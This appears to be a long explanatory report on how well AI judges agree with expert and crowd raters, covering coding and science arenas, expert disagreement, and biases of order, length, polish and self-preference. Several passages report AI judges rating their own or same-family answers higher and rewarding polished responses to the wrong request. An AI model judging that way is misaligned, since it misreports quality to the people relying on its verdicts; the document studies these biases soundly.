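Running code gives experts firmer evidence than an impression of the text. On BigCodeArena, a voting site modelled on Chatbot Arena, users see two AI-written programs and can run both before they vote. When one user asked for a website with a photo gallery, the code for both programs looked reasonable, but only one produced a good grid of pictures when it ran.

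In *BIGCODEARENA*, Zhuo, Jin and colleagues (2025) asked two programmers with more than five years' experience to relabel 470 randomly chosen sessions. They worked blind, ran all the code, tried out the results and had up to ten minutes per session. One matched the original voters 80.4% of the time and the other 86.0% (kappas of 0.61 and 0.72). The two experts matched each other 83.2% of the time, the average of their rates with the voters, so by this measure a voter was as good as a third expert.

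These voters weren't a typical crowd. They included 15 volunteers whom the researchers had recruited for their programming experience, and the sample contained only sessions in which somebody had run the code. The Arena voters in the earlier audit had much less information when they compared programs. Zhuo and colleagues suggest that the remaining disagreements arose mainly because both programs often worked but handled input or error messages differently.

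They also tested AI judges on about 4,700 of the votes, with the options A, B or tie. Most judges agreed with the voters more often when they could see the programs' output, including screenshots. GPT-4o's agreement rose from 54.6% to 63.8%, and Claude Sonnet 4's from 56.7% to 62.3%. Qwen2.5-VL-72B reached the highest agreement, 66.2%. However, InternVL3-78B's agreement fell from 57.3% to 46.8%.

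Nobody compared the judges with the two experts, but the published disagreement rates still put an upper limit on how often an expert could have sided with a judge against a voter. An expert can do so only when the expert disagrees with the voter. The second expert disagreed with voters on 14.0% of sessions, while the best judge disagreed with them on 33.8%. If the 470 sessions are typical, that expert could have sided with the judge in at most 14.0/33.8 = 41% of the judge's disagreements with voters. The real share is probably well below this, because it would reach 41% only if the judge agreed with the expert every time the expert disagreed with a voter.

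The first expert disagreed with voters more often, on 19.6% of sessions, which raises the limit to 58%. So the voters were more accurate than the best judge according to one expert and probably according to the other. The voters had an advantage partly because they could click buttons and play the games, while the judges saw only logs and still images.

### Researchers' votes on scientific answers

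We can set the same kind of limit for *SciArena*, where researchers vote on answers to questions about scientific literature. Each of the first 102 researchers had published at least two peer-reviewed papers and had an hour of training. For 400 pairs of answers, a second researcher from a closely related field voted independently and agreed with the first researcher 82% of the time. When researchers judged their own pairs again at least two weeks later, they made the same choice 94% of the time.

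AI judges agreed with the original voters far less often than the second researchers did. On 2,000 votes without ties, where guessing would score 50%, OpenAI's o3 matched the original voters 65.1% of the time, o4-mini 64.8% and GPT-5 63.2%. The second researchers disagreed with the original voters 18% of the time and o3 disagreed 34.9% of the time, so the second researchers could have sided with o3 in at most 18/34.9 = 52% of its disputes with those voters. This is a rough figure because the two rates come from different samples and the second researchers' 82% agreement rate may include ties.

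Three of the project's researchers reviewed 150 of its public votes and felt able to assess 133. They judged 98 clearly reasonable, 23 debatable and 12 wrong. If 9% of votes are wrong and o3 disagrees with 34.9%, o3 can have corrected a plainly wrong vote in at most about a quarter of its disagreements. In the rest, either o3 was wrong or the vote was debatable. It isn't clear that the researchers assessed the votes blind, though.

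SciArena's voters knew the field and what they had meant to ask. They also gave more weight to whether citations supported the text than to how many there were. This makes it less likely that the judges disagreed with them because the voters were swayed by answers that only looked scholarly.

### Judging an hour's worth of professional work

The longest expert comparisons, which took more than an hour each on average, come from OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). Professionals from 44 occupations compared pieces of work from their own occupations, such as spreadsheets, slide decks and legal documents. In the main comparisons, an AI model had produced one piece and a human professional the other.

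The company also trained an AI grader, based on GPT-5, to make the same comparisons. It agreed with a human grader 65.7% of the time, while two human graders agreed 70.8% of the time. A tie counts as half an agreement with either winner, so a grader that always called a tie would score at least 50%. The AI grader's margin above 50% was about three quarters of the human graders' margin.

This study has no crowd labels, so it can't show whether the experts would prefer the crowd's verdicts to the AI grader's. It does show that a second expert predicted an expert's choice better than the AI grader did, even though the grader used a model from OpenAI's strongest family at the time. But the experts may have agreed partly because they could recognise some of the AI work. Patwardhan and colleagues removed the models' names from the files but left the style unchanged. OpenAI's models used many em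 dashes, and Grok occasionally called itself Grok. If professionals tend to mark down work that looks machine-made, they will agree with each other for a reason that has little to do with its quality.

The AI grader agreed least with the human graders on work by OpenAI's more capable models. Patwardhan and colleagues connect this with earlier evidence that models favour their own output. Human graders also agreed less with each other on work by capable models, because it was harder to tell apart from a professional's, but that explains only part of the AI grader's lower agreement with them. Patwardhan and colleagues recommend human experts for grading, and they excluded 12 of the 220 public tasks, including some that needed internet access, because the AI grader couldn't handle them reliably.

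GPT-6 is newer than all of these judges and does far better on questions with an answer key. It is less certain that it would also match experts' preferences better. On SciArena, GPT-5 did no better than the older o3, and on BigCodeArena, Claude Sonnet 4 matched the voters slightly less often than the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

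## When experts disagree with each other, is there a right answer?

Using an expert to settle a dispute makes sense if another expert would probably settle it the same way. The two graduate students who checked Arena votes chose the same response on 79% to 90% of pairs, but the two experts judging each pair in MultiPref disagreed 50.1% of the time. When experts split that often, the verdict on a disputed pair depends partly on which expert judges it.

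### Experts split where models split

*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) compared people and models at coding texts, which means deciding whether a text fits a category such as "fiscal policy". Coders judge one text at a time against a written definition, so the task differs from preference labelling. The tasks came from 14 published political science studies. Nakamura, Tan and Yean, all PhD students, worked from the same instructions as 13 language models and 165 crowdworkers.

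For two of the studies, five specialists with PhDs in political science also coded 20 texts each. Half were the texts on which the models agreed most, and half were those on which they agreed least.

| Who is compared | Agreement where models agreed most | Agreement where models agreed least |
|---|---|---|
| **Two experts** | 93.3% | 60.0% |
| **Two PhD students** | 93.3% | 60.0% |
| **Two models** | 98.6% | 57.1% |
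| **Two crowdworkers** | 60.4% | 65.6% |
| **An expert and a model** | 89.5% | 56.4% |
| **An expert and a crowdworker** | 68.3% | 65.8% |

The way the researchers picked the texts explains the models' drop, but not the experts'. Coin tosses would agree half the time, so 60% agreement is very low. Each column covers only 20 texts, so all these rates are rough.

Crowdworkers were less reliable than the models. On the easier texts, they matched the experts 68.3% of the time, compared with 89.5% for the models. Across the 14 tasks, crowdworkers also agreed with the PhD students less than the models did.

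If every text has a right label and experts err independently, experts who agree on 93.3% of texts are each right about 97% of the time, and experts who agree on 60% are each right about 72% of the time.

An expert who is right 72% of the time is a poor referee. Let r be the expert's accuracy on disputed pairs and s the share of disputes in which the AI judge is really right. The expert sides with the judge when both are right or both are wrong, so if the expert errs equally often either way:

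observed share = rs + (1 − r)(1 − s)

Random expert errors pull the share of disputes a judge appears to win towards 50%, whichever side is ahead. If experts are right on 72% of disputed pairs, a judge that is right in 80% of disputes would appear to win only 0.72 × 0.80 + 0.28 × 0.20 ≈ 63%. If the Arena experts were that accurate, GPT-4's average share of 54% would correspond to a true share of about 59%.

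Some of the experts' errors may not be errors, because unclear instructions can leave two labels equally defensible. In one of the 14 tasks, coders had to decide whether a text discussed an adversary's domestic politics. The PhD students' agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was about 0.27. They then wrote more explicit rules, including what to do in mixed cases, and coded the same texts again, which raised their alpha to 0.64. Knowing what they had meant by the new rules must have helped the students, but several models that had only the written rules also reached alphas of 0.54 to 0.64 with them.

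Nakamura and colleagues conclude that a human label shouldn't automatically take precedence when a person and a model disagree. GPT-5.5 helped draft the instructions and was also one of the models tested, which could have skewed the result. However, the result held for the stronger models when the team used instructions from three other research projects. In one of these, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 each agreed with the original coders at an alpha of about 0.44, compared with 0.45 among the coders themselves.

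### Doctors, lawyers and other professionals

Professionals who assess AI responses also often disagree. HealthBench is a set of medical conversations in which physicians decided whether a chatbot's response met a written criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these decisions by 186 physicians, who disagreed on 22.5% of cases. Little of this is explained by some physicians being stricter than others, since the physician's identity accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in labels. The criterion accounted for 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% includes real differences between responses as well as disagreement about the same response, so it isn't a measure of error.

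Physicians had separately decided as a group which conversations lacked context or were ambiguously worded, and which raised questions that medicine hasn't settled. Missing context or ambiguous wording multiplied the odds of disagreement by 2.55, which would raise a 20% chance to about 39%. Unsettled medical questions made no difference, possibly because doctors can agree that the evidence is unclear and that a good response should admit it. Adding the missing details to a conversation might therefore prevent some disputes, although they explained only about 3% of the variation.

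In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 51 practising lawyers to assess legal work on 30 tasks, such as revising an indemnification clause in a client's favour. The researchers told Claude Opus 4.6 to write work that was excellent, good or intermediate on six qualities, including depth and precision, and they treated the intended level as the right answer. For each task, a lawyer either compared the pieces two at a time or scored each one against a rubric, a detailed list of points to award or deduct.

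When lawyers compared two pieces, they chose the one with the higher intended level 66.9% of the time. Their rubric scores put that piece ahead only 54.2% of the time, counting ties as half. A rubric score also took longer, with a median of 4.7 minutes against 1.9 for a comparison. If the intended levels were right, the same pool of experts gave much more accurate labels by comparing pieces than by scoring them. The rubrics may have missed what made one piece better, since about three quarters of the comparisons on individual criteria were ties.

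A lawyer's preference matched the majority of the other lawyers 66.2% of the time, so one lawyer's verdict is weak evidence. Pooling the lawyers' preferences worked much better. Each task and pair of levels had about 17 judgements, and if 17 people are each right 67% of the time and err independently, their majority is right about 93% of the time. The rankings from the pooled preferences followed the intended order closely, with an average correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.15 for the rubrics.

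The better work was also usually longer. The researchers regenerated the weaker piece in 300 pairs to reverse which was longer, and had lawyers judge again. They estimated that length accounted for about 66% of the lawyers' margin over chance, and that without it the 66.9% would fall to about 56%. This correction may be too large, because legal work often has to cover unlikely cases and good work may need the space. But if lawyers just favour longer documents, pooling the judgments of 17 lawyers would make that bias look like agreement about quality.

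Experts may also disagree with their earlier selves. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (Lin, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) studied nine experts who scored business proposals based on patents. When experts scored some of the proposals again about three months later, 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, 25% fell by a point and 37.5% rose by a point. All three figures are multiples of one eighth, so the recheck may have covered as few as eight scores.

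The researchers also tried to make Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, imitate each expert's scoring. Telling the model an expert's stated criteria as well as their professional background made the imitation worse for seven of the nine experts and better for one. Lin and colleagues suggest that experts rely partly on knowledge they can't put into words, or that they worked out their criteria after judging. The model may also have been too weak to apply the criteria. It matched 36% of scores for technical validity but only 4% for innovativeness. Random guessing on a five-point scale would match 20%.

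In an astronomy pilot, the labels seem to have been the problem. Mao (2026), in *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery*, had computer systems propose research questions from papers published before a cut-off date. Raters then read later abstracts and marked each question as answered, partly addressed, posed but still open, or not addressed. On 90 questions, the two human raters had a kappa of only 0.17. One was a non-expert involved in the project and the other a professional annotation team, so the low kappa doesn't show that astronomers disagree.

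Five AI judges agreed with the professional team about as poorly, with kappas of 0.17 to 0.26, but two of the newest models had a kappa of 0.60 with each other. A team that checked its judge only against another model would have thought the labels much more reliable than they were. Mao blames the poor agreement on the categories, which didn't specify how much evidence counts as an answer, and recommends measuring agreement between people before scoring any judge against them.

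### Why people prefer different responses

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, looked for the causes of disagreement in preference labels. They used MultiPref and HelpSteer2, an NVIDIA dataset in which three to five people scored each response. They counted a pair of responses as diverging if people preferred different ones and at least one person's preference was more than slight. By this definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 diverged.

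The researchers developed ten categories of cause from 100 diverging pairs in each dataset:

| Cause | Example of what divides people | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Underspecified prompt** | Whether "pretend you are" a database server calls for a description or a command prompt | 20% | 22% |
| **Style:** length | 356 words or 53 on whether to give a gold or silver necklace | 38% | 44% |
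| **Style:** format | A numbered list or headings to compare two kinds of hot pot | 20% | 32% |
| **Style:** aesthetic taste | Two bean recipes in the manner of "Jabberwocky" | 14% | 22% |
| **Style:** complexity | How much physics to use when explaining Schrödinger's cat | 10% | 10% |
| **Refusal:** safety | Whether to describe ways of physically disciplining a pet | 16% | 0% |
| **Refusal:** capability | Whether to attempt a garbled sum or say it can't be done | 4% | 4% |
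| **Refusal:** comply or refuse | Whether to help design a game about overthrowing the US government | 5% | 4% |
| **Refusal:** two kinds of refusal | How to reject the premise of a loaded question about Latinos | 20% | 0% |
| **Errors in a response** | A wrong algorithm that some people miss or don't mind | 14% | 24% |

The shares add up to about 160% in each dataset because disagreement over a pair can have several causes. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from differences in what people like rather than from annotation errors.

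The table shows that people often had something reasonable to disagree about, but it can't show how many labels were mistakes. The researchers inferred the causes by reading the pairs, and they agreed moderately with each other about them (kappas of 0.59 and 0.58). Their list has no category for an annotator who misread the prompt or clicked the wrong button. Length alone is also a doubtful explanation, because many pairs that people agree on must differ in length too. We would need the same count for those pairs to know how much length contributes to disagreement.

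The researchers then gave an AI judge pairs with different levels of human agreement and recorded how often it named a winner instead of a tie:

| What people thought | Judge named a winner, MultiPref | Judge named a winner, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Agreed on a winner** | 73.1% | 64.6% |
| **Agreed on a tie** | 42.6% | 51.9% |
| **Split** | 73.8% | 57.3% |
| **Split, with strong preferences on both sides** | 76.0% | 65.0% |

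On MultiPref, the judge was as decisive when people disagreed about a pair of responses as when they agreed. Zhang and colleagues think it should have called more ties. That criticism is fair when people split evenly, but debatable when three in four prefer the same response.

A bigger problem is that the judge tended to favour the same side. When people disagreed about whether a chatbot should comply or refuse, the judge chose the compliant response 68% of the time and the refusal 18% of the time. Between two refusals, it favoured those that recommended professional help over those that just said the chatbot couldn't comply. On another set of prompts, which were underspecified, a judge gave an average of 8.5 out of 10 to responses that covered several interpretations and 6.9 to responses that asked the user what they meant. A chatbot designed to be cautious or to ask questions would therefore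 lose points for a policy that many people prefer.

### When the question or the standard changes

Whether people disagree about a pair of responses can depend on how they are asked to judge it. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 students on a graduate computer science course label 720 pairs of responses, with two students per pair. Each student judged the same pairs in two ways at different times, rating each response separately from 1 to 5 in one task and choosing between the two in the other.

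Overall agreement was similar in the two formats, but the disputed items were mostly different. Their overlap was only 0.25, where 1 means the same items were disputed in both formats. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that few items are ambiguous in every format and that the two tasks measure somewhat different things.

Random mistakes could produce the same result, though. If a student misreads one pair on Monday and a different one on Friday, the disputed pairs will change even if the format has no effect. Having the students do the same task twice would have shown how much the disputed pairs change when the format stays the same. Even so, the finding is a reason not to delete a pair as hopelessly ambiguous after one disagreement.

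Standards can also change while the responses stay equally good. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* analysed 1.26 million blind Chatbot Arena votes on models whose versions didn't change between May 2023 and August 2024. Within a given pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In fourteen pairs that users judged often in both years, it rose from 15.5% to 23.3%.

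Changes in who visited the site don't fully explain the increase, because the share also rose by 1.90 points a month among voters whom the researchers could follow for at least a month. They identified voters by internet address, so some of these "voters" may have been several people. The increase remained after the researchers accounted for the prompts' language, subject and difficulty.

People's choices between the models were much steadier. When voters named a winner in 2024, they chose the stronger model about as often at the end of the period as at the start. Someone who rejects both responses today may have accepted one of them last year, and may still think that one is better. So asking which response is better is safer than asking whether a response is good enough, at least when the labels come from different years.

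### Noise, or a record of different people

One view is that this disagreement is noise, and that every pair of responses has one true label, which people report with errors. Borgohain and Mariathas use a version from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and colleagues, who distinguish a judge's general strictness, their reactions to particular cases, and variation from one occasion to the next. The usual advice is to write clearer rules and to collect and combine more independent labels.

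That advice worked when the political scientists clarified their rules and when the lawyers' preferences were pooled. It works badly when people want different things. A majority vote on the birthday toasts gives the same label whether 60% of readers prefer the warm one or all of them do, and collecting more labels won't change what the other 40% prefer.

The other view is that disagreement is information about people, so a dataset should record how many people chose each response. Lin and colleagues want evaluations to represent several expert perspectives, and Zhang and colleagues take a similar approach with a reward model that gives each response an average score and a spread. Together, these determine how much the gap between two responses' scores varies from person to person. A gap of less than half a point in either direction counts as a tie.

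Suppose response A leads B by half a point on average, and the gap follows a bell curve:

| Standard deviation of the gap | Prefer A | Tie | Prefer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0.5 points** | 50% | 48% | 2% |
| **2 points** | 50% | 19% | 31% |

A standard reward model gives each response a single score with no spread, so it would treat these two cases alike. Yet hardly anyone would mind getting A in the first case, and nearly a third of people would prefer B in the second.

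On MultiPref, the new model predicted people's preferences about as well as a standard one, at 66.4% and 66.3%. It was better at recognising disagreement, though still far from reliable. Given one pair of responses that sharply divided people and one that didn't, it would pick out the divisive pair 61.5% of the time, compared with 45.8% for the standard model and 50% for guessing.

Keeping the whole distribution of labels also has problems. If three people in ten miscount the days because they forget the leap year, the distribution will show 30% support for a wrong answer, and nobody should train a chatbot to treat that answer as a valid opinion. Most datasets have too few labels per pair to measure a split. With four labels on a pair that divides the public evenly, the standard error of the observed share is 25 percentage points. And the split describes only the people asked, so a response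 preferred by 60% of crowdworkers may not be preferred by 60% of users.

Some disagreements between experts come from errors and others from real differences, so it is useful to tell them apart. Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) tried this in *VariErr NLI*. Four annotators judged whether one statement follows from another in 500 items, each giving one or more labels with a one-sentence reason. At least a month later, they saw everyone's labels and reasons, including their own, with the names removed, and decided whether each reason made sense.

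In one item, annotators read that a newspaper's price for preprints might be as low as 5 or 6 cents apiece, and judged whether preprints can cost as much as $5. Two answered that the text didn't settle it, because it gave only the low end of the price range. A third thought the text ruled out $5, and a fourth thought it supported $5. The last two rejected their own reasons when they saw them again.

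On 37.6% of the items, at least one label lost the support of everyone who had given it. Alpha rose from 0.35 to 0.50 when the researchers kept only labels that their own annotators still supported, and to 0.69 when they kept only those that most of the other annotators accepted. Removing unpopular labels tends to raise alpha anyway, but people withdrawing their own reasons is good evidence of error. Even after the other annotators' review, the items had an average of 1.28 acceptable labels, so the original disagreement included some good alternative answers as well as many bad labels.

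These annotators judged statements, not preferences, and "I like this one more" isn't a reason others can accept or reject. For pairs that remain unclear, Nakamura and colleagues suggest reporting a range. Suppose a new chatbot wins 45 of 100 comparisons and loses 25, and the other 30 could reasonably go either way. Its win rate is between 45% and 75%, depending on how we decide those 30. A single figure would hide how much the result depends on choices that the evidence doesn't settle.

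### When an expert should overrule everyone else

An expert's verdict on a disputed pair should override the AI judge and the original annotator if it meets three conditions:

- The expert can check a fact that decides between the responses, for instance by running the code or looking up the statute.
- The expert gives a reason that another person can verify without relying on the expert's reputation.
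- Other experts reach the same verdict without seeing the first expert's answer or the judge's.

None of these is enough alone. The physicists who wrote calculations for TheoPhysEval could check their own answers and still got several wrong. A reason can also sound good without settling the dispute. Labellers called GPT-4's reasoning reasonable in 75% of disputes but mostly kept their original votes. And experts can agree because they share a bias, such as the preference for longer work that the lawyers may have had.

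It is still worth having several experts judge each pair independently. If three experts are each right 72% of the time and err independently, they will all agree on about 40% of pairs, and their shared verdict will be correct about 95% of the time. The other 60% of pairs need a closer look at the experts' reasons.

Suppose an AI judge prefers a lease summary that gives the notice period as 30 days, and a lawyer prefers one that gives it as 60. The lawyer points to the clause that sets it at 60 days, and two colleagues, working separately, choose the same summary for the same reason. The lawyer's choice should be treated as correct, even if most crowd annotators agreed with the AI judge. If both summaries had the right notice period and the lawyer just liked the firmer tone of one, the dataset should record that choice as one more preference.

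## Where do AI judges miss what the user wanted?

An AI judge can understand both responses and still pick the one the user didn't want. An answer key won't catch this, because the chosen response may contain nothing false. For example, a judge might prefer a polished, accurate email to a landlord that apologises for late rent, even though the user said not to mention it.

One way to look for an AI judge's mistakes is to change something the user wouldn't care about and see whether the verdict changes. Researchers have done this with the order and length of the responses, and they have a related test for whether judges favour their own answers.

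### Order

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each first-turn MT-Bench question twice, which produced pairs of very similar answers. Three judges then compared each pair in both orders:

| Judge | Same verdict in both orders | Favoured the first answer | Favoured the second answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4** | 65.0% | 30.0% | 5.0% |
| **GPT-3.5** | 46.2% | 50.0% | 1.2% |
| **Claude v1** | 23.8% | 75.0% | 0.0% |

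Claude seems to have been biased towards the name "Assistant A" as well as towards the first position. When the researchers renamed the assistants, it favoured the first answer in 11% of pairs and the second in 29%.

The table makes order bias look more harmful than it usually is. Even people couldn't always tell these answers apart, and if a user would be equally happy with either answer, the judge does no harm by picking the first.

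Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges on ordinary MT-Bench pairs, where the answers differ more. They measured how often each judge chose the answer in one position and compared that with the 50% expected of an unbiased judge. The gap was 0.4 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.6, 4.5 for GPT-4o, 8.3 for GPT-5.4 and 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B, a small open model. Newer models were not always less biased, though GPT-5.4 might have done better if the researchers had not switched off its reasoning.

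A judge that favours the first answer on some pairs and the second on equally many would score zero on this measure, so it is also useful to count reversals, where the judge changes its choice when the answers are swapped. Among 16 of the judges, the median reversal rate was 9% on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench. If one response is better and the judge reverses its choice, exactly one of its two verdicts is wrong. A team that shows each pair once, in random order, would therefore get about 4.5% of its labels wrong for this reason at the MT-Bench rate and 8.5% at the JudgeBench rate. With GPT-6, which reversed only 0.9% of its JudgeBench verdicts in the test described earlier, the figure would be less than 0.5%.

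Repeating the question with the responses in the same order doesn't reveal order bias. Qwen 3 8B gave almost exactly the same verdicts each time, with a reliability of 0.99 out of 1, but had the largest order bias of the 21 models.

The size of the position bias also depends on the task. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a bias of only 4.1 points on MT-Bench. But when it compared summaries in *BayesJudge* (2026), its verdicts in the two orders conflicted on 908 pairs. It chose whichever summary came second on 794 of those pairs and whichever came first on just one. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026), judges always called a tie between two identical plain answers, but order affected their verdicts when one answer included what looked like citations. A team therefore can't rely on a published figure for its judge and has to swap the order on its own pairs.

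Zheng and colleagues note that people have position biases too. To compare the size of these biases with those of AI judges, people would have to judge the same pairs in both orders, with enough time in between to forget their first choice. Order wouldn't explain all of their reversals, since people sometimes change their minds when they judge the same pair twice.

### Length

A longer response may be better because it contains more, so a preference for long responses isn't necessarily a bias. To test whether AI judges favor length itself, Zheng and colleagues padded 23 answers that contained a numbered list. They had GPT-4 reword each list without adding information, then put the reworded list before the original, so that five points became ten. GPT-3.5 and Claude v1 each preferred the padded version in 21 of the 23 cases, while GPT-4 preferred it in 2.

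Norman and colleagues tested the newer judges for length bias by correlating the difference in length between two answers with the verdict. The correlation was below 0.011 for all 21 judges, and the researchers conclude that length bias has become much less of a practical concern, at least with the one prompt they used.

These correlations are suspiciously small. If longer MT-Bench answers tend to be better, even a fair judge should choose them more often. MT-Bench provides about 4,800 verdicts per judge when every pair appears in both orders, and two unrelated sets of 4,800 numbers would correlate by more than 0.011 almost half the time. It would be odd for all 21 judges to fall below that. The calculation may have reversed the order of the answers without reversing the length difference, which would make the two orders nearly cancel out.

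Elaborate writing barely lowered GPT-6's accuracy on RM-Bench, which is better evidence that the strongest judges resist padding. Padding may still mislead other judges on specialised work. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025), AI systems sat a Polish legal qualifying exam, and the AI examiner overvalued long answers in the expected style. It sometimes rated answers with fatal flaws as close to a pass.

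People also favour longer responses, perhaps more than the best judges do. When the lawyers compared legal work, length accounted for an estimated two thirds of their margin over chance, but that task is too different from RM-Bench to compare people and judges precisely.

### The judge's own answers

Judges may also favour responses they wrote themselves. On MT-Bench, GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate about 10% higher than people did, and Claude v1 gave its own a win rate 25% higher. But both also favoured some other models, and GPT-3.5 didn't favour itself. Zheng and colleagues couldn't tell whether the higher win rates were due to self-preference.

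When a model ranks its own answer first, that answer may really be the best one. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) accounts for this by comparing the model's ranking of its answer with other models' rankings of the same answer. Suppose a model ranks its own answer first, and a panel of other models ranks it third on average. The answer's quality can't explain the two-place gap, because all the models ranked the same text. On a set of medical questions, every judge, including models whose answers rarely came first, ranked its own answer higher than the outside judges did.

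Hiding the models' names would have done little to reduce the judges' self-preference, since it was about 8% lower when they could see which model had written each answer. A detailed marking guide didn't reduce it either.

A judge can favour its own writing without recognising it. A model that has learned the wrong dose for a medicine will put that dose in its answer and then approve the answer because the dose looks right. Another model from the same company may have learned the same mistake, so using it as the judge might not solve the problem. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) tests whether judges favour models from their own family, using judges that never score their own outputs. It also records the probability the judge assigns to each response, to see whether this explains the preference.

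Self-preference doesn't always show up. GPT-4 didn't seem to favour its relative GPT-4-Turbo in the audit of Arena votes. The medical result doesn't show that the judges were wrong about their own answers, because the outside judges were AI models too and could have shared a mistake.

### Polished answers to the wrong request

For *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*, Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023) built LLMBar, which tests AI judges on 419 pairs of responses. In each pair, one response follows the instruction and the other doesn't. The researchers took 100 pairs from existing datasets, correcting or discarding any without a clearly better response, and designed the other 319 to mislead a judge.

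To build the largest group of misleading pairs, the researchers matched each instruction with a similar one that asked for something different. A weaker model answered the original instruction, and a stronger model, or sometimes a person, answered the similar one. In an invented example, a user asks for three questions to put to a landlord, and the more polished response is a guide to renting a flat. The researchers kept pairs that usually fooled ChatGPT and then checked them by hand.

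Two of the paper's authors who hadn't built the pairs judged a sample of 80 and agreed with each other on 94%. If they erred independently, each was right about 97% of the time. Most careful people may do worse, because these two knew what the test was for.

| | Ordinary pairs | Misleading pairs |
|---|---|---|
| **Two experts:** agreement | 90% | 95% |
| **GPT-4, plain prompt:** accuracy | 93.5% | 73.1% |
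| **GPT-4, with general rules:** accuracy | 95.5% | 80.8% |
| **GPT-4, best prompt:** accuracy | 96.0% | 82.8% |
| **Reward model trained on human labels:** accuracy | 70.0% | 38.0% |
| **Reward model trained on AI labels:** accuracy | 68.0% | 31.1% |

One rule was that GPT-4 should first consider whether a response honestly carries out the instruction. With the rules, GPT-4 made over a quarter fewer errors on the misleading pairs, so some of those errors came from a lack of guidance on what to prioritise. When GPT-4 had to explain its reasoning before giving a verdict under the same rules, its accuracy fell from 80.8% to 76.6%. Zeng and colleagues found that the written reasoning was often biased further towards the more polished response.

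The closest comparison of this bias in people and AI judges comes from the two reward models, one trained on human labels and the other on AI labels. On the misleading pairs, where guessing would be wrong half the time, the model trained on human labels chose the wrong response 62% of the time and the one trained on AI labels 69%. Both models therefore seem to have learned from their labels to prefer polish over following instructions. The seven-point gap may overstate how much more the AI labels contributed to this bias, because the researchers had selected the pairs using AI judges from the same project that released both reward models.

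Newer judges do much better on LLMBar. *IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes LLMBar as approaching saturation and introduces a harder test with 842 instructions. Each instruction contains about five demands, for example on length, format or tone. The judge receives a checklist and marks which demands each response meets, and the researchers use its marks to rank up to eight responses from the same model. One response counts as better than another only if it meets every demand the other does and at least one more.

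The score is a rank correlation, where 1 means the judge put every pair of responses in the right order and −1 means it reversed them all. People scored 0.755, Gemini 3 Pro 0.609, GPT-5.1 0.525 and DeepSeek-V3.2 0.395. If there were no ties, people would have put about 88% of pairs in the right order and Gemini about 80%. For the human score, two students marked each response and an inspector helped resolve disagreements, so one hurried annotator would probably do worse. Models released since then may improve on the AI scores.

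The judges were furthest behind people on demands about style and social situation. They did best on demands about numbers and format, which have clearer standards.

A judge giving ordinary preference labels doesn't get a checklist, so it has to work out what the user wants. Without the checklist, Gemini 3 Flash's score fell from 0.57 to 0.51 overall, and from 0.60 to 0.46 in conversations with several turns. In a long conversation, the user may expect the chatbot to remember a request from several messages earlier.

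### What dietitians and psychologists noticed

Users have some needs that they don't state in the prompt but that a professional would know to consider. In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) asked ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists to compare answers from GPT-4o and GPT-3.5. Each group judged answers to 25 questions from its own field and explained its choices. For each field, GPT-4 and ten laypeople judged the same pairs.

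| Who is compared | Dietetics | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| **Two experts** | 75% | 72% |
| **Experts and GPT-4** | 64% | 60% |
| **Experts and GPT-4**, told to act as an expert | 68% | 64% |
| **Lay people and GPT-4** | 80% | 80% |
| **Lay people and GPT-4**, told to act as an expert | 76% | 76% |

The rates involving GPT-4 are all multiples of 4%, which suggests that the researchers counted each of the 25 questions once. If so, telling GPT-4 to act as an expert changed its agreement with the experts by a net one question in each field. The gap between lay people and experts is less certain than it looks because it comes from only four questions in dietetics and five in mental health.

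If each pair had one better answer and everyone erred independently, these rates would imply that a dietitian was right about 85% of the time and GPT-4 about 70%. GPT-4 would then be right in about 28% of its disagreements with dietitians and about 27% of its disagreements with psychologists.

The experts' reasons make it more plausible that GPT-4 was wrong in many of these disputes. One dietitian objected to a misleading claim about carbohydrates and risk. Another wanted an answer to warn a person with diabetes about the dangers of a ketogenic diet, which is very low in carbohydrates. A psychologist called one response harmful because it offered a likely diagnosis based on a couple of vague symptoms. GPT-4 often overlooked such problems, and its explanations tended to repeat details from the prompt and the responses.

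GPT-4 also tended to treat more detailed answers as clearer, while the experts wanted plain language that a patient could understand. One psychologist preferred a short list of common symptoms because the reader might have obsessive-compulsive disorder, and too much information could worry them needlessly. But the experts sometimes valued detail. One dietitian praised an answer for explaining why it recommended each food, since this would help the client make their own choices.

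GPT-4's judgments mostly matched the experts' on whether an answer should refer the reader to a professional. They also sometimes favored an encouraging tone, as the experts' did.

### Sarcasm costs more than a wrong fact

Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, studied what judges reward when told to consider several qualities. They used Arena-Hard-Auto, a test that scores a chatbot by how often a judge prefers its responses to those of an older GPT-4 model. They asked the judge for an overall verdict and for separate ratings of correctness, safety, completeness, conciseness and style.

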